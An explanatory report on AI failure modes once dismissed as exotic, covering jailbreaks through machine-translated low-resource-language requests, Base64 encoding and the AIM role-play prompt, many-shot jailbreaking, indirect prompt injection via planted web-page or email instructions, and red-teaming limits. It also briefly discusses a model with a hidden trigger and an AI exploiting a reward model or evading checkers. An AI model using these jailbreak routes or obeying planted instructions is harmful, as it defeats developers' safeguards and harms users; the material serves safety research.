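# AI failure modes dismissed as exotic that later became common in deployment

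## Language models, their safety tests and the attacks on them

In 2023 GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable language model, refused 99% of the 520 harmful requests in a standard test set when they were in English. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, used Google Translate to translate the same requests into Zulu. They added no trick wording, and GPT-4 answered 53% of the requests.

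A failure case is a specific input that makes a model do something its developer meant to prevent, such as a request in Zulu that gets a harmful answer. Some failure cases that testers find look odd, and someone must then make a plausibility judgement about whether similar inputs will occur often enough in real use to matter. Failures are considered implausible, or exotic, if they seem too strange or unlikely, or seem to require too many resources, to occur that often. A developer who finds only exotic failures may conclude that the model is safe enough to release.

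Three kinds of failure affect how much anyone can rely on such judgements. In the first, a model complies with a harmful request written in a low-resource language, one with little text available for training models, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. The second is many-shot jailbreaking, in which a user fills a very long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, so that the model continues the pattern. The third is indirect prompt injection, in which someone other than the user plants instructions in a web page or email, and a model that reads it follows them.

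### Training and safety training

A language model takes in text and calculates how likely each possible token, or piece of text, is to come next. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) puts a token at roughly three-quarters of an English word. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the response is complete. Because the choice is usually partly random, the same question can get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next.

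Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, which sets its weights, the billions of numbers it uses to compute its output. Most of the model's abilities come from this stage, including some competence in any language or code in that text. A pre-trained model only continues the text it receives. Post-training turns it into an assistant that gives useful responses, and safety training is the part of post-training that teaches it to refuse or avoid harmful ones.

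OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document for that model, describes how OpenAI used human feedback to train it. Human trainers first wrote examples of good responses, which GPT-4 learned to imitate. They then ranked several of its outputs from best to worst, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. Finally, a learning algorithm adjusted GPT-4 so that its outputs scored higher with the reward model. Engineers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback. They call the model being adjusted the policy, meaning the learned rule that turns inputs into outputs.

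To train GPT-4 on when and how to refuse, OpenAI added a separate GPT-4 grader that sorted responses by a written rubric into categories such as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, disallowed content and a safe answer. Training rewarded the model for refusing prompts known to be harmful and for answering prompts known to be harmless. OpenAI also had its models rewrite forbidden requests into nearly identical harmless ones, so that GPT-4 would learn to tell them apart. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 complied with requests for disallowed content 82% less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

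Training of this sort teaches by example, so the choice of examples matters a great deal. OpenAI drew the main set of prompts for the rubric training from messages that users had already sent (with their consent), and added prompts from testers, other datasets and its own models. This is a sensible way to cover common requests, but it poorly covers those that hardly anyone has made yet. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that it had built and tested its safeguards mostly in English. It had some evidence that they carried over to other languages, but had not tested this robustly. GPT-4 had meanwhile learned usable Zulu in pre-training. Researchers use the term mismatched generalisation for this kind of gap, in which a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training does not cover.

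### Prompts, context windows and examples

A prompt is the text that a model receives. It usually includes the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and any document the user has attached, as well as the message the user types, all joined into one run of tokens. The context window is the maximum length of that run. At the start of 2023 it was about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, according to *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a research summary by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. By April 2024 some models could take a million tokens or more, the length of several long novels.

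Windows of that size have since become a normal product feature. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Unveils 5X Expansion for Claude’s Prompt Window* dates the million-token version of Claude Sonnet 4 to August 2025 and lists Google, OpenAI and Alibaba models with the same capacity and a Meta model with ten times as much. The News International's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for tough technical tasks* notes that Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's flagship of November 2026, also takes a million tokens. Customers want windows this large to fit whole codebases and stacks of research papers.

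A longer window also lets a user teach the model more within a single prompt. If a prompt lists a few English words with their French translations and ends with an English word alone, the model will supply the French without being asked to translate. This is called in-context learning, and *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) traces its first demonstration to GPT-3. The model's weights do not change, so the effect lasts only while the examples remain in the window.

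Language models generally perform better when the prompt contains more examples. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Google DeepMind, 2024) reports significant gains across a wide variety of tasks from increasing the number of examples from a few to hundreds or thousands. A model can also pick up bad patterns this way. Anthropic gave Claude 2 invented dialogues in which an assistant answers harmful questions. Claude 2 still refused such questions after a handful of dialogues, but began to answer them after a much larger number (the researchers tested up to 256).

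### Chatbots and agents

An agent is a model connected to tools, so that it can open web pages, read files, run programs or send messages, whereas a chatbot only replies with text. The agent works in a loop in which the model writes a command, ordinary software carries it out, and the result is added to the context window as more tokens, which the model uses to write its next command. *Introducing Operator* (Willison, 2025) quotes a looser definition that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave at the launch of the company's first agent: "You give them a task and they go off and do it."

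That first agent, Operator, controlled a web browser, and in January 2025 only subscribers paying $200 a month could use it. ChatGPT agent followed in July 2025. VentureBeat reported that it could log in to a user's accounts, download a file and work on it with typed commands.

OpenAI introduced its current agents, called dots, in September 2026. They act without waiting for a prompt. According to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), they watch a user's email and calendar for changes, browse on their own cloud computer, sign in to websites with the user's permission and make purchases that the user confirms. In December 2026 OpenAI extended them to its $20-a-month plan. Dots still need explicit consent before changing a password or permanently deleting data, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in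 enterprise AI push*.

For safety testing, an agent differs from a chatbot in that its mistakes turn into actions and much of what it reads now comes from strangers. OpenAI wrote that the agent in its Atlas browser may encounter untrusted instructions in emails and attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums and arbitrary web pages. A successful attack might, for example, make the agent forward a sensitive email or send money, according to the company.

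### Red teams and the size of their tests

Developers use red teams, made up of people and sometimes programs, to attack a model and find failures to fix before release. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022 and engaged more than 50, from fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity, law and nuclear risk. It started with a hypothesis about where the worst risks lay, tested those areas, adjusted the hypothesis, and ran further rounds as it added safeguards.

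Alongside the experts' testing, OpenAI ran automatic tests using sets of prompts meant to draw out content such as hate speech or advice on self-harm. Software and human reviewers judged the responses. Researchers usually report the result of an attack test, such as the 53% for Zulu, as an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the unwanted behaviour.

Red teamers find the problems they think to look for. OpenAI conceded that its experts typically had ties to English-speaking, Western countries, and that its choice of experts had likely influenced how they tested the model. A team with several Zulu speakers might well have found the language gap in an afternoon, though that is a guess.

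Even a perfectly chosen red team can test only a small fraction of the messages a widely used model receives. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, observe that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in public use process billions a day. If one message in a million triggered some failure, a test of 1,000 messages drawn at random from real traffic would have about one chance in a thousand of catching it. Chatterji and colleagues found that ChatGPT's consumer users sent roughly 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. At that volume, the same failure would happen about 2,600 times a day. Red-team members who deliberately try to cause failures find them much more often than random sampling does, but only for the kinds of input they try.

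A test can also use the right input and still miss the failure. Jones and colleagues sampled many responses to each query and found that many queries had a small chance of producing the harmful behaviour. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability. If it is one in 500, a tester who tries the query once will almost certainly record a refusal.

The deployment distribution, the mix of inputs a model meets in real use, also keeps changing after testing ends. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in July 2025 and more than 1.2 billion by the autumn of 2026. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people who mainly use a language other than English now make up over half of active users. Among languages with at least a million users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had the largest percentage gains in share between July 2023 and June 2026. A tester choosing languages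 based on traffic from early 2023 would have had little reason to include Burmese.

### Attacks by users and attacks by third parties

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. The user writes an input to get behaviour that safety training was meant to prevent and, if the model refuses, tries something else. Two methods are translating a harmful request into Zulu and filling a long prompt with examples of compliance. Models also refuse less reliably when a Zulu speaker asks a harmful question in Zulu without trying to evade safety training.

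In indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user attacks the model, and the user is often the victim. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* in February 2023, when companies had just begun to connect language models to search engines and other software. Until then, they wrote, people had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. They showed that an attacker could instead put instructions in a web page, even in text invisible to human readers, and wait for a model to retrieve the page. They demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat and described how an attacker could reach an email assistant by sending it an email.

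The attack works because a model receives its user's instructions and the material it is reading in the same form, as tokens in one window. Greshake and colleagues describe this as a blurred line between data and instructions. Training a model to refuse harmful requests helps less here than against a jailbreak, because the model also has to determine where an instruction came from. A request for help with a weapon is harmful whoever makes it, but "Forward the latest invoice to this address" is legitimate from the mailbox's owner and theft from a stranger's web page.

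### The three failures and the products around them

Researchers described indirect prompt injection almost two years before OpenAI released its first agent. But Anthropic published its findings on many-shot jailbreaking after developers had already released models with context windows several hundred times longer than those of earlier models.

| Failure | When researchers described it | What changed in the products |
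|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | In February 2023 Greshake and colleagues showed that text planted in a web page can take control of a model that reads it. | Bing Chat and ChatGPT plugins connected models to outside material in early 2023; Operator (January 2025), ChatGPT agent (July 2025) and dots (September 2026) could also act on it. |
| Harmful requests in low-resource languages | In autumn 2023 Yong and colleagues got GPT-4 to answer about half of a set of harmful requests by translating them into Zulu. | ChatGPT, launched in November 2022, grew to more than 1.2 billion weekly users by autumn 2026, and by June of that year over half of its active users mainly used a language other than English. |
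| Many-shot jailbreaking | In April 2024 Anthropic reported that a long enough run of examples overrides a model's safety training. | Context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023 to a million or more by April 2024, and several large developers offered a million tokens by August 2025. |

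## The argument that implausible failures show a model is safe

In *Red teams*, a post of 28 May 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that a red team looks for a plausible scenario in which a system would fail catastrophically, and that finding none counts as evidence that the system is safe.

In practice, red teams nearly always find something, so the case for release comes to depend on the word "plausible". To argue that the known failures are too strange to matter, a developer needs four premises:

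1. The search covered the inputs that matter.
2. All the failures it found lie within some set of inputs, such as harmful requests in Zulu.
3. Inputs in that set are rare in deployment.
4. They will stay rare for as long as the model is in use.

If all four hold, failures in deployment will be rare. A little probability shows how the premises fit together. Call the set S. Every failure happens on an input that is either inside S or outside it, so

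P(failure) ≤ P(input is in S) + P(input is outside S and the model fails on it).

Premises 3 and 4 concern the first term. If one message in a million is a harmful request in Zulu, such requests can cause failures on at most one message in a million. The second term depends on how well the red team searched and whether it drew the boundaries of S correctly. Evidence that Zulu requests are rare does not reduce the second term, which is easy to forget when arguing about how odd the known failures look.

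A low failure rate may also not show that a model is safe. Christiano wrote in 2018 that powerful systems may quickly cause irreversible damage if they fail, even if failure is unlikely. A failure rate that is acceptable when the failure is a chatbot swearing may be far too high for an agent that can move money.

### How much a failed search proves

The main objection to premise 1 is that testers miss whatever they lack the time or skill to find. In 2018 Christiano illustrated this by supposing that it takes 2^N seconds to find the Nth failure. On that assumption, the 20th failure takes about 12 days to find and the 30th about 34 years. A red team would give up somewhere between the two. The real world is far more complex than any test, and would produce failures the team never found.

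Christiano also proposed an experiment that shows the difficulty on a small scale. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, built a filter for a language model that continued fan fiction. The filter had to block any sentence in which a character was injured. Contractors attacked it by writing passages that described injuries but that it would score as safe. The researchers retrained the filter on those passages, on machine-made paraphrases of them, and on further attacks that the contractors wrote with a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the filter's score and suggested replacements.

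The retraining made failures harder to find. With the tool, contractors needed 13 minutes on average to beat the original filter and 26 minutes to beat the final one. Without it, they needed 20 and 44 minutes.

The rise in those times was not good evidence that few failures remained. The passages that beat the final filter worked nearly as well on earlier versions, so most of those weaknesses had probably been there from the start. When the researchers attacked the filters themselves with the same tool, they got more blatant injuries past them than the contractors had, which they attributed partly to the two groups' different ways of looking for failures. A developer who had relied on the contractors alone would have underestimated how severe the remaining failures were.

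The reply is that a failed search for flaws is still evidence, and stronger evidence when the searchers are better. Cryptographers rely on this reasoning. In a joint statement of December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote that systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them", but they were announcing that researchers testing unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Those weaknesses had always existed. Surviving earlier attempts was good evidence that the systems could resist similar attackers, but much weaker evidence that they could resist attackers with more capable tools.

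### Drawing a line around the failures

The difficulty with premise 2 is choosing the set of inputs, because any list of failures fits within more than one. After GPT-4 answered harmful requests in Zulu, a tester could have described the problem as affecting requests in Zulu, in any low-resource language, or in any form that safety training had not covered. All three descriptions fit the results, but they cover very different shares of real traffic. A developer who wants to release the model has an incentive to prefer the narrowest.

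Testers can check which inputs belong to the set that causes a failure by changing one feature of the input at a time. If the same requests also succeed in Scots Gaelic, "requests in Zulu" was too narrow a description of the set. If they don't succeed in any widely spoken language, the set probably has something to do with how much text the model saw in training. Ziegler and colleagues found some reason to think this kind of generalising is possible. Training their filter on earlier attacks also made it harder to beat with later, tool-assisted ones, so different attacks exploited some of the same weaknesses.

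The method works only for features that the tester thinks to change. A tester who varies a prompt's language but not its length will not find out whether the model is vulnerable to many-shot jailbreaking.

### Four reasons why an input might be rare

Premise 3 is the plausibility judgement itself. A developer can defend it on four grounds, and each needs its own evidence.

The developer may believe that nobody sends such inputs, and message logs can support this if the product already has users. But the logged messages come mostly from people who weren't trying to make the model fail, and someone who wants a harmful answer will look for inputs that produce one.

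A failure may also seem implausible because the model cannot handle the input that would trigger it. A model that cannot process Zulu cannot give a useful answer in it, and a context window of 4,000 tokens cannot fit hundreds of long example dialogues. Ability tests can establish such limits quite firmly, but only for the model tested. Its successor may handle Zulu well and have a context window hundreds of times larger.

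An input can also be rare because the attack that produces it takes more computing time, money or skilled labour than anyone would spend. These requirements fall as hardware improves, and they can fall much faster when someone discovers a better method.

Finally, outsiders may have no way to get the input to the model. Attackers can fool image classifiers by adding carefully chosen noise to a picture, and earlier researchers had shown that such attacks also work on agents trained by reinforcement learning. On the podcast AXRP (2020), Adam Gleave, who studies attacks on AI systems, pointed out that an attacker normally cannot add noise to a robot's sensor, and that anyone with that much control has much easier ways to break the robot. He and his colleagues therefore studied an attacker that was another agent in the same environment and could influence the victim only by how it behaved.

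The strongest objection to premise 3, whichever ground the developer chooses, is that an input that is rare in ordinary traffic may become common once an attacker benefits from sending it. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* lists being "optimized against" among the situations that may justify assuming the worst. In its example, ten smart people check an unaligned AI's proposed actions for hidden traps, and it expects the AI to find something they miss. Nicholas Carlini's talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* makes a similar point about language models, which may look aligned on natural inputs even though people want good behaviour in the worst case.

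The reply is that attackers also have limits, which a developer can estimate. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) does this for an AI system that might exploit a "helper", such as a second model that scores its outputs during training. Exploitation is more likely if the system gains directly from it, is more capable, has more computing power, and knows more about the helper. These considerations also apply well to human attackers, who don't need a clever prompt if they have a stolen password.

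But the same essay warns against relying on secrecy. Human researchers have carried out many successful attacks without seeing a system's code or weights, and without first trying the attack on that system. An argument for safety is therefore much stronger if it rests on outsiders being unable to reach the model than on their not knowing how it works.

Christiano's household robot is a good test of these grounds. He imagined it mistaking a cat for a casserole, and thought this very unlikely without an adversary. That seems right for a private kitchen, since cats don't look much like casseroles and their owners have no reason to disguise them. An attacker who could alter the robot's camera images could do plenty of damage more directly, as Gleave observed of sensors in general.

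The judgement is weaker if an outsider can cause the mistake with an object, such as a printed pattern on the cat's collar, because the attacker then needs no access to the robot. Carlini's talk uses a tabby cat to show how easily image classifiers go wrong. A leading model recognised the cat with 88% confidence, but an attacker could make it err by adding a perturbation to the picture. Whether such images are a practical threat to deployed systems is a separate question.

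The judgement also leaves out the number of robots, which matters because a mistake that is very unlikely in one kitchen may still happen somewhere among millions of kitchens.

### An input that no red team could make

Christiano's other example is harder for red teams. It involves a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string called a digest. Software compares digests to check whether two files are the same. A collision is two different files with the same digest. The hash function SHA-1, which the US agency NIST issued as a standard in 1995, was still widely used when Christiano wrote. SHA-1 collisions must exist, because there are far more possible files than digests, but nobody had produced one.

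Suppose a system behaves well unless its input contains a SHA-1 collision. A red team could test it for years and find nothing wrong, because they could not produce the one input that would make it fail. If someone later published a collision, the system would fail in use.

That took less than nine months. Google's *Announcing the first SHA1 collision* (2017), dated 23 February, presented two PDF files with different contents and the same SHA-1 digest. Google and CWI, a research institute in Amsterdam, had worked on them for two years. The attack took about nine quintillion SHA-1 computations, which used 6,500 years of ordinary processor time and 110 years of graphics processor time, spread over many machines. SiliconANGLE's *Google cracked SHA-1 encryption standard* (2017) reported the researchers' estimate that such an attack could cost as little as $110,000 on rented cloud computers.

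A real system then failed on this input within hours. According to PCWorld's *SHA-1 collision can break SVN code repositories* (2017), someone added the two PDFs to the code repository of WebKit, a browser engine, and corrupted it. The files probably came from a developer who was trying to make WebKit safer, not from an adversary. In the discussion of a request titled *Add a test verifying cache deduplication is not sensitive to SHA1 collision attack*, Michael Catanzaro reported the next morning that the commits were gone but the repository was still broken.

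Christiano meant his example to show what red teams cannot do, and the collision supports that point, so it would be unfair to call the example a mistake. SHA-1 was a weak choice for an impossible input, because cryptographers had known of a theoretical attack since 2005 and NIST had deprecated the function in 2011. Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin (2015), in *Freestart collision for full SHA-1*, had already produced a collision in its internal compression function, using 64 graphics processors for ten days. The example works just as well with a stronger hash function.

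The continued use of SHA-1 by companies is a better example of a plausibility judgement that went out of date. Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues (2017) write in *The first collision for full SHA-1* that many in the industry had been reluctant to replace it, and that a key reason was that an actual collision had seemed impractical for eleven years. These companies had relied on an attack needing too much computing power, but the amount needed fell. According to the attack's website, by Stevens, Karpman and colleagues, brute force would have kept 12 million graphics processors busy for a year, while the new attack needed 110 for the same time. A smartphone could find a collision for MD5, an older hash function, in 30 seconds.

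Premise 4 can fail in this way even when premise 3 was true on the day of release. In a more recent example, alignment researchers in 2019 discussed a model that behaves badly only when given a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Testers could not then be sure that such an input was possible. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had produced with the company's Claude model. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day. Anyone with an internet connection could now give the proof to a model with this trigger.

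A defender of premise 4 can argue that the input only has to stay rare until the next review, provided that the developer can still change the system. NIST deprecated SHA-1 six years before anyone produced a collision, so its users had ample warning. A company that runs a model on its own servers can likewise retrain or withdraw it. This defence is much weaker for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies. The defence also assumes that the warning comes early enough, but WebKit had only a few hours between the announcement and the damage.

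### Other reasons for setting a failure aside

Developers also set failures aside for reasons that have nothing to do with frequency, and these are easy to confuse with implausibility.

A mild failure does little harm each time it happens, however common it is. The harm to the cat would be rare but serious, whereas a chatbot might give slightly rude answers to misspelled questions thousands of times a day without much consequence.

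A failure is out of scope if the developer has decided that a particular test or team does not deal with it. For example, the maker of a language model might leave the handling of malicious emails to the companies that build email assistants. This decision determines who is responsible for the problem, but the emails may still be common.

An unmeasured failure is one whose frequency nobody has tried to estimate. OpenAI acknowledged that it had tested GPT-4's safeguards mostly in English, but it did not predict that users would rarely make harmful requests in other languages. Critics who read such an acknowledgment as dismissing the risk, and developers who take it as reassurance, both mistake a lack of data for a prediction that the failure will be rare.

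"Contrived" describes how a tester made an input. The two PDFs were extremely contrived, and making them took two years of research and an enormous computation. Once they were published, anyone could copy them for free. An input can be very easy to reuse even if it was very hard to invent, so the effort behind a test is a poor guide to how often the input will appear later.

### Strange failures as symptoms

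A strange failure can matter even if nobody ever sends that input again, because it may come from a weakness that ordinary inputs also expose. Yong and colleagues, for example, used machine translation to put harmful requests into Zulu. A Zulu speaker who asks a harmful question in their own language encounters the same mismatched generalisation, even though a sceptic might be right that few criminals would bother to translate their requests.

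A comment on *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay about adversarial examples, applies this view to machine learning in general. The commenter takes such examples as a sign that systems do not necessarily learn what their developers want. On that reading, training on the examples patches the system without fixing the underlying fault.

The fan-fiction experiment gives this view only partial support. Ziegler and colleagues also tested their filters on about 100,000 passages that nobody had designed to fool them, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The original and final filters each missed two of these, so training on thousands of strange failures made no visible difference to ordinary ones. Perhaps the two kinds had different causes. The filters were also so strict that they blocked about a quarter of harmless passages, which left very few misses to compare. The researchers acknowledged that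 random sampling is an inefficient way to measure such a reliable system.

The practical objection to treating every oddity as a symptom is that testers have limited time. A team that looks hard at a language model will find more strange failures than it can investigate, so it must rank them. If it spends a week on an attack that nobody will use, it has less time for attacks that people are already using. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025) observes that a large part of red-teaming research goes into jailbreaks, and argues that teams should give priority to realistic threats.

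This is a fair point, and some ranking is unavoidable. But a tester who ranks failures only by how odd the input looks will discard some that are symptoms of a wider problem, and a quick check can often identify these. After a model answers a machine-translated request in Zulu, the tester can ask a few Zulu speakers to put similar questions in their own words. If the model answers those too, the failure belongs near the top of the list, however artificial the first request was. The same check would have found nothing in WebKit's repository, because ordinary files do not collide. The danger there came entirely from the strange input, so the useful thing to track was the falling cost of producing colliding files.

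## Harmful requests translated into low-resource languages

GPT-4 learned Zulu in pre-training, but it learned to refuse harmful requests mostly from English examples. Whether it refused such a request in another language therefore depended on how well its refusal training generalized to that language.

### A warning from encoded text

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, July 2023) named this kind of gap mismatched generalisation. The paper contrasted it with a second weakness, competing objectives, in which a prompt makes a model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse, for example by telling it to begin its answer with cheerful agreement. Mismatched generalisation needs no such conflict, because the model answers the unfamiliar input as if it were harmless.

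Their main demonstration used Base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters, digits and symbols. The researchers encoded 32 harmful prompts, most of them based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming, and asked for replies in Base64. GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 34% of them and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 to 38%. In plain English, GPT-4 answered 3% of the same prompts and Claude answered none.

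GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker OpenAI model, answered only 3% of the encoded prompts because it generally could not read the code, not because it was safer. About 91% of its responses were unclear. GPT-4 could read the code, and that ability made it vulnerable. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models would not solve the problem, since each new ability gives attackers another route unless safety training covers it.

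A forecaster could have predicted the language failure from this in broad terms. Wei and colleagues even listed translation into other languages as a way to disguise a prompt, though they did not include it in the 30 attack methods they measured. But there were also reasons to expect languages to be safer than Base64. Earlier researchers had claimed that safety training carries over between languages, and an Italian sentence has much more in common with an English one than an encoded string does. The forecaster would also have needed to know that GPT-4 was good enough at Zulu to give harmful help in it, even though models did poorly in low-resource languages in most published evaluations.

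The Base64 result was a strong reason to test other languages, but it could not show in which ones the safeguards would fail. The test would have been cheap, since translating 520 short requests into one language cost about a dollar at Google's 2023 price of two cents per 1,000 characters.

### GPT-4 in twelve languages

In autumn 2023, Yong and colleagues machine-translated 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public dataset, into twelve languages. They sent the translations to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, using settings that removed most of the randomness from its replies, and translated the replies back into English.

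Each reply received one of three labels. A "bypass" stayed on topic and either encouraged the harmful aim or offered at least one step towards it. A "reject" was a refusal, including replies in which GPT-4 said it didn't understand the language. All other replies were labelled "unclear".

| Language of the request | Bypass (%) | Reject (%) | Unclear (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 |
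| Italian | 0.6 | 99.2 | 0.2 |
| Hindi | 6.5 | 91.9 | 1.5 |
| Thai | 10.4 | 86.0 | 3.7 |
| Bengali | 13.3 | 80.8 | 6.0 |
| Guarani | 16.0 | 18.3 | 65.8 |
| Hmong | 28.9 | 4.6 | 66.5 |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1 | 45.2 | 11.7 |
| Zulu | 53.1 | 17.1 | 29.8 |

The paper's best-known figure, 79%, is higher than any of these because it counts a request as successful if it worked in at least one of the four low-resource languages (Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani). This represents an attacker who tries one language after another until something works. If success in each language had been independent of the others, the combined rate would have been

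1 − (0.47 × 0.57 × 0.71 × 0.84) ≈ 84%.

Trying all four low-resource languages succeeded on 79% of requests. That is a little lower than if the attempts had been independent, so some requests tended to fail in all four. Extra attempts do not explain most of the gap between languages, though. Four tries in mid-resource languages succeeded on only 22% of requests, and four in high-resource languages other than English on 11%. The 79% figure applies to a persistent attacker with a translation tool and would overstate the success rate of someone who speaks only Guarani.

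In its unclear replies, GPT-4 sometimes repeated phrases until the text became nonsense, or explained what a computer virus was when asked to release one. It also took "script" to mean a play. When a request was in Hmong or Guarani, it often just identified the language or translated the request into English.

Unclear replies make some languages look safer than they were. GPT-4 refused fewer than 5% of the Hmong requests, a much lower share than in Zulu. Among replies that clearly helped or refused, it helped 86% of the time in Hmong, 76% in Zulu and 49% in Scots Gaelic. The attack's lower success rate in Hmong came from poor comprehension or poor translation, though Yong and colleagues did not establish which, and developers should not rely on either as a lasting safeguard.

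However, a bypass was not always much use to an attacker. Yong and colleagues compared the answers to translated requests with those from AIM, a popular English jailbreak that asks the model to play an amoral character. AIM succeeded on 56% of the requests, and its answers were more detailed and used more sophisticated terms. The researchers suspected that this was because GPT-4 wrote better in English. An answer could also count as a bypass without giving an attacker much help. One Zulu request asked for a tool to get around government censorship, and the paper lists GPT-4's answer, that a VPN does this, as an example of a bypass. The 53% figure is good evidence of how often the safeguards failed, but it overstates how often an attacker would have got serious help.

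The Base64 attack succeeded on only 0.2% of these requests. Yong and colleagues thought OpenAI might have added a defence against it by then. If so, OpenAI had fixed the published example of mismatched generalisation but left the same weakness in Zulu.

Their experiment showed that translation worked, but not why. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) looked for the cause inside models, using 18 languages. A model represents text as vectors, or long lists of numbers, and certain directions among those vectors are associated with refusing. Roughly, if h is the vector for a request and r is a refusal direction, the model refuses when the projection of h onto r is large enough. Harmful requests in low-resource languages produced projections that were too small, so they did not trigger a refusal even though the mechanism for refusing was intact. This fits Wei and colleagues' account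 well, and it suggests that a developer may only need to connect new languages to refusals the model has already learned.

### Speakers and attackers

A developer who dismissed the Zulu result on the assumption that nobody would write to a chatbot in Zulu would be overlooking two groups of people, whom Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied separately in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*. In their "unintentional" scenario, people ask a question in their own language and get an unsafe answer without trying to evade anything. In the "intentional" scenario, an attacker combines another language with a jailbreak.

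Researchers collected 315 harmful English prompts and had native speakers translate them into nine languages. To simulate users who bypass safeguards unintentionally, they sent the translations unmodified. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to about 1% of the prompts in English, an average of 3.6% in Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, and 10.2% in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, gave unsafe answers to under 1% in English, 14.9% across Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and 28% in Bengali alone.

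Bengali has about 285 million native speakers. Deng and colleagues classed it as low-resource because it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages used in pre-training. Yong and colleagues, using a different classification, put it in the middle group. Despite using different prompts and translation methods, the two teams got almost the same result for GPT-4 in Bengali, about 13%.

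One of the prompts asked how to hide self-harm from other people. ChatGPT responded safely in English and Chinese but tended to give unsafe answers in Thai and Swahili. Someone asking this may be in distress and not attempting a jailbreak. The 10% figure, however, is a share of harmful prompts, many written by red-teamers, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary conversations lead to unsafe answers.

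The claim that "nobody would write in Zulu" was never true of people who speak Zulu. Yong and colleagues put the number of low-resource language speakers at about 1.2 billion. Many of them also speak a language that models handle well, and in 2023 many had never used a chatbot. But a developer who releases a product worldwide, with a model that can converse in Zulu, should expect some Zulu speakers to write to it in Zulu.

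It was once reasonable to dismiss deliberate attacks of this kind as exotic, because an English speaker who needed a human translator for every request and answer would have found an easier method. By 2023, Google's paid translation service covered 77 low-resource languages and could translate a typical AdvBench request of about 80 characters for less than a fifth of a cent. Its translations also worked in attacks: when Deng and colleagues used them in place of human translations, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate went from 10.2% to 11.2%.

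Translation may not be the main threat, since AIM alone worked about as well in English and gave better answers, but an attacker can combine the two. In their intentional scenario, Deng and colleagues put the English AIM prompt in front of the translated requests. GPT-4's unsafe rate was 28% when the request was in English and averaged 41% in the other languages. Trying every language in turn produced at least one unsafe answer for 79% of requests.

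Whether a language was high- or low-resource mattered much less here. GPT-4's rate was 40% in high-resource languages and 45% in low-resource ones. ChatGPT's average rate was 81% when only the request was translated and AIM stayed in English. It fell to 59% when AIM was translated too, with the largest falls in low-resource languages, perhaps because the model could not fully interpret the translated prompt.

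Deng and colleagues also showed that a small amount of training data could narrow the gap. They gave ChatGPT further training on 500 question-and-answer pairs in ten languages, most of which ChatGPT had written and translated itself. Its unsafe rate in the unintentional scenario fell from 10.2% to 4.0%. However, the model became less useful as the share of safety examples rose, with accuracy on two general multilingual tests falling from 47% when none of the pairs were safety examples to 35% when all of them were.

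Multilingual safety training may not make a model safer in languages it leaves out. SeaLLM-v2, a model trained for Southeast Asian languages, gave unsafe answers to 4% of the prompts in Thai and 6% in Javanese, but to 26% in Bengali and 30% in Swahili.

### How far the gap has closed

By 2026 the strongest models were nearly as safe in some of the larger low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) repeated Deng and colleagues' test on 13 newer models. The average unsafe rate was 24.5% in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese and 22.2% in the high-resource languages, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 were very slightly safer in the low-resource languages.

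Other models still did clearly worse in the low-resource languages, Mistral Large 3 by 8.8 percentage points and Llama 3.1-8B, a small model anyone can download, by 17.4. Lee and colleagues write that all the frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had a gap of less than one point, but their own figure for Gemini 3 Pro is 2.8. The gap measures only the difference between languages, and even in high-resource languages these 13 models gave unsafe answers to more than a fifth of the harmful prompts on average.

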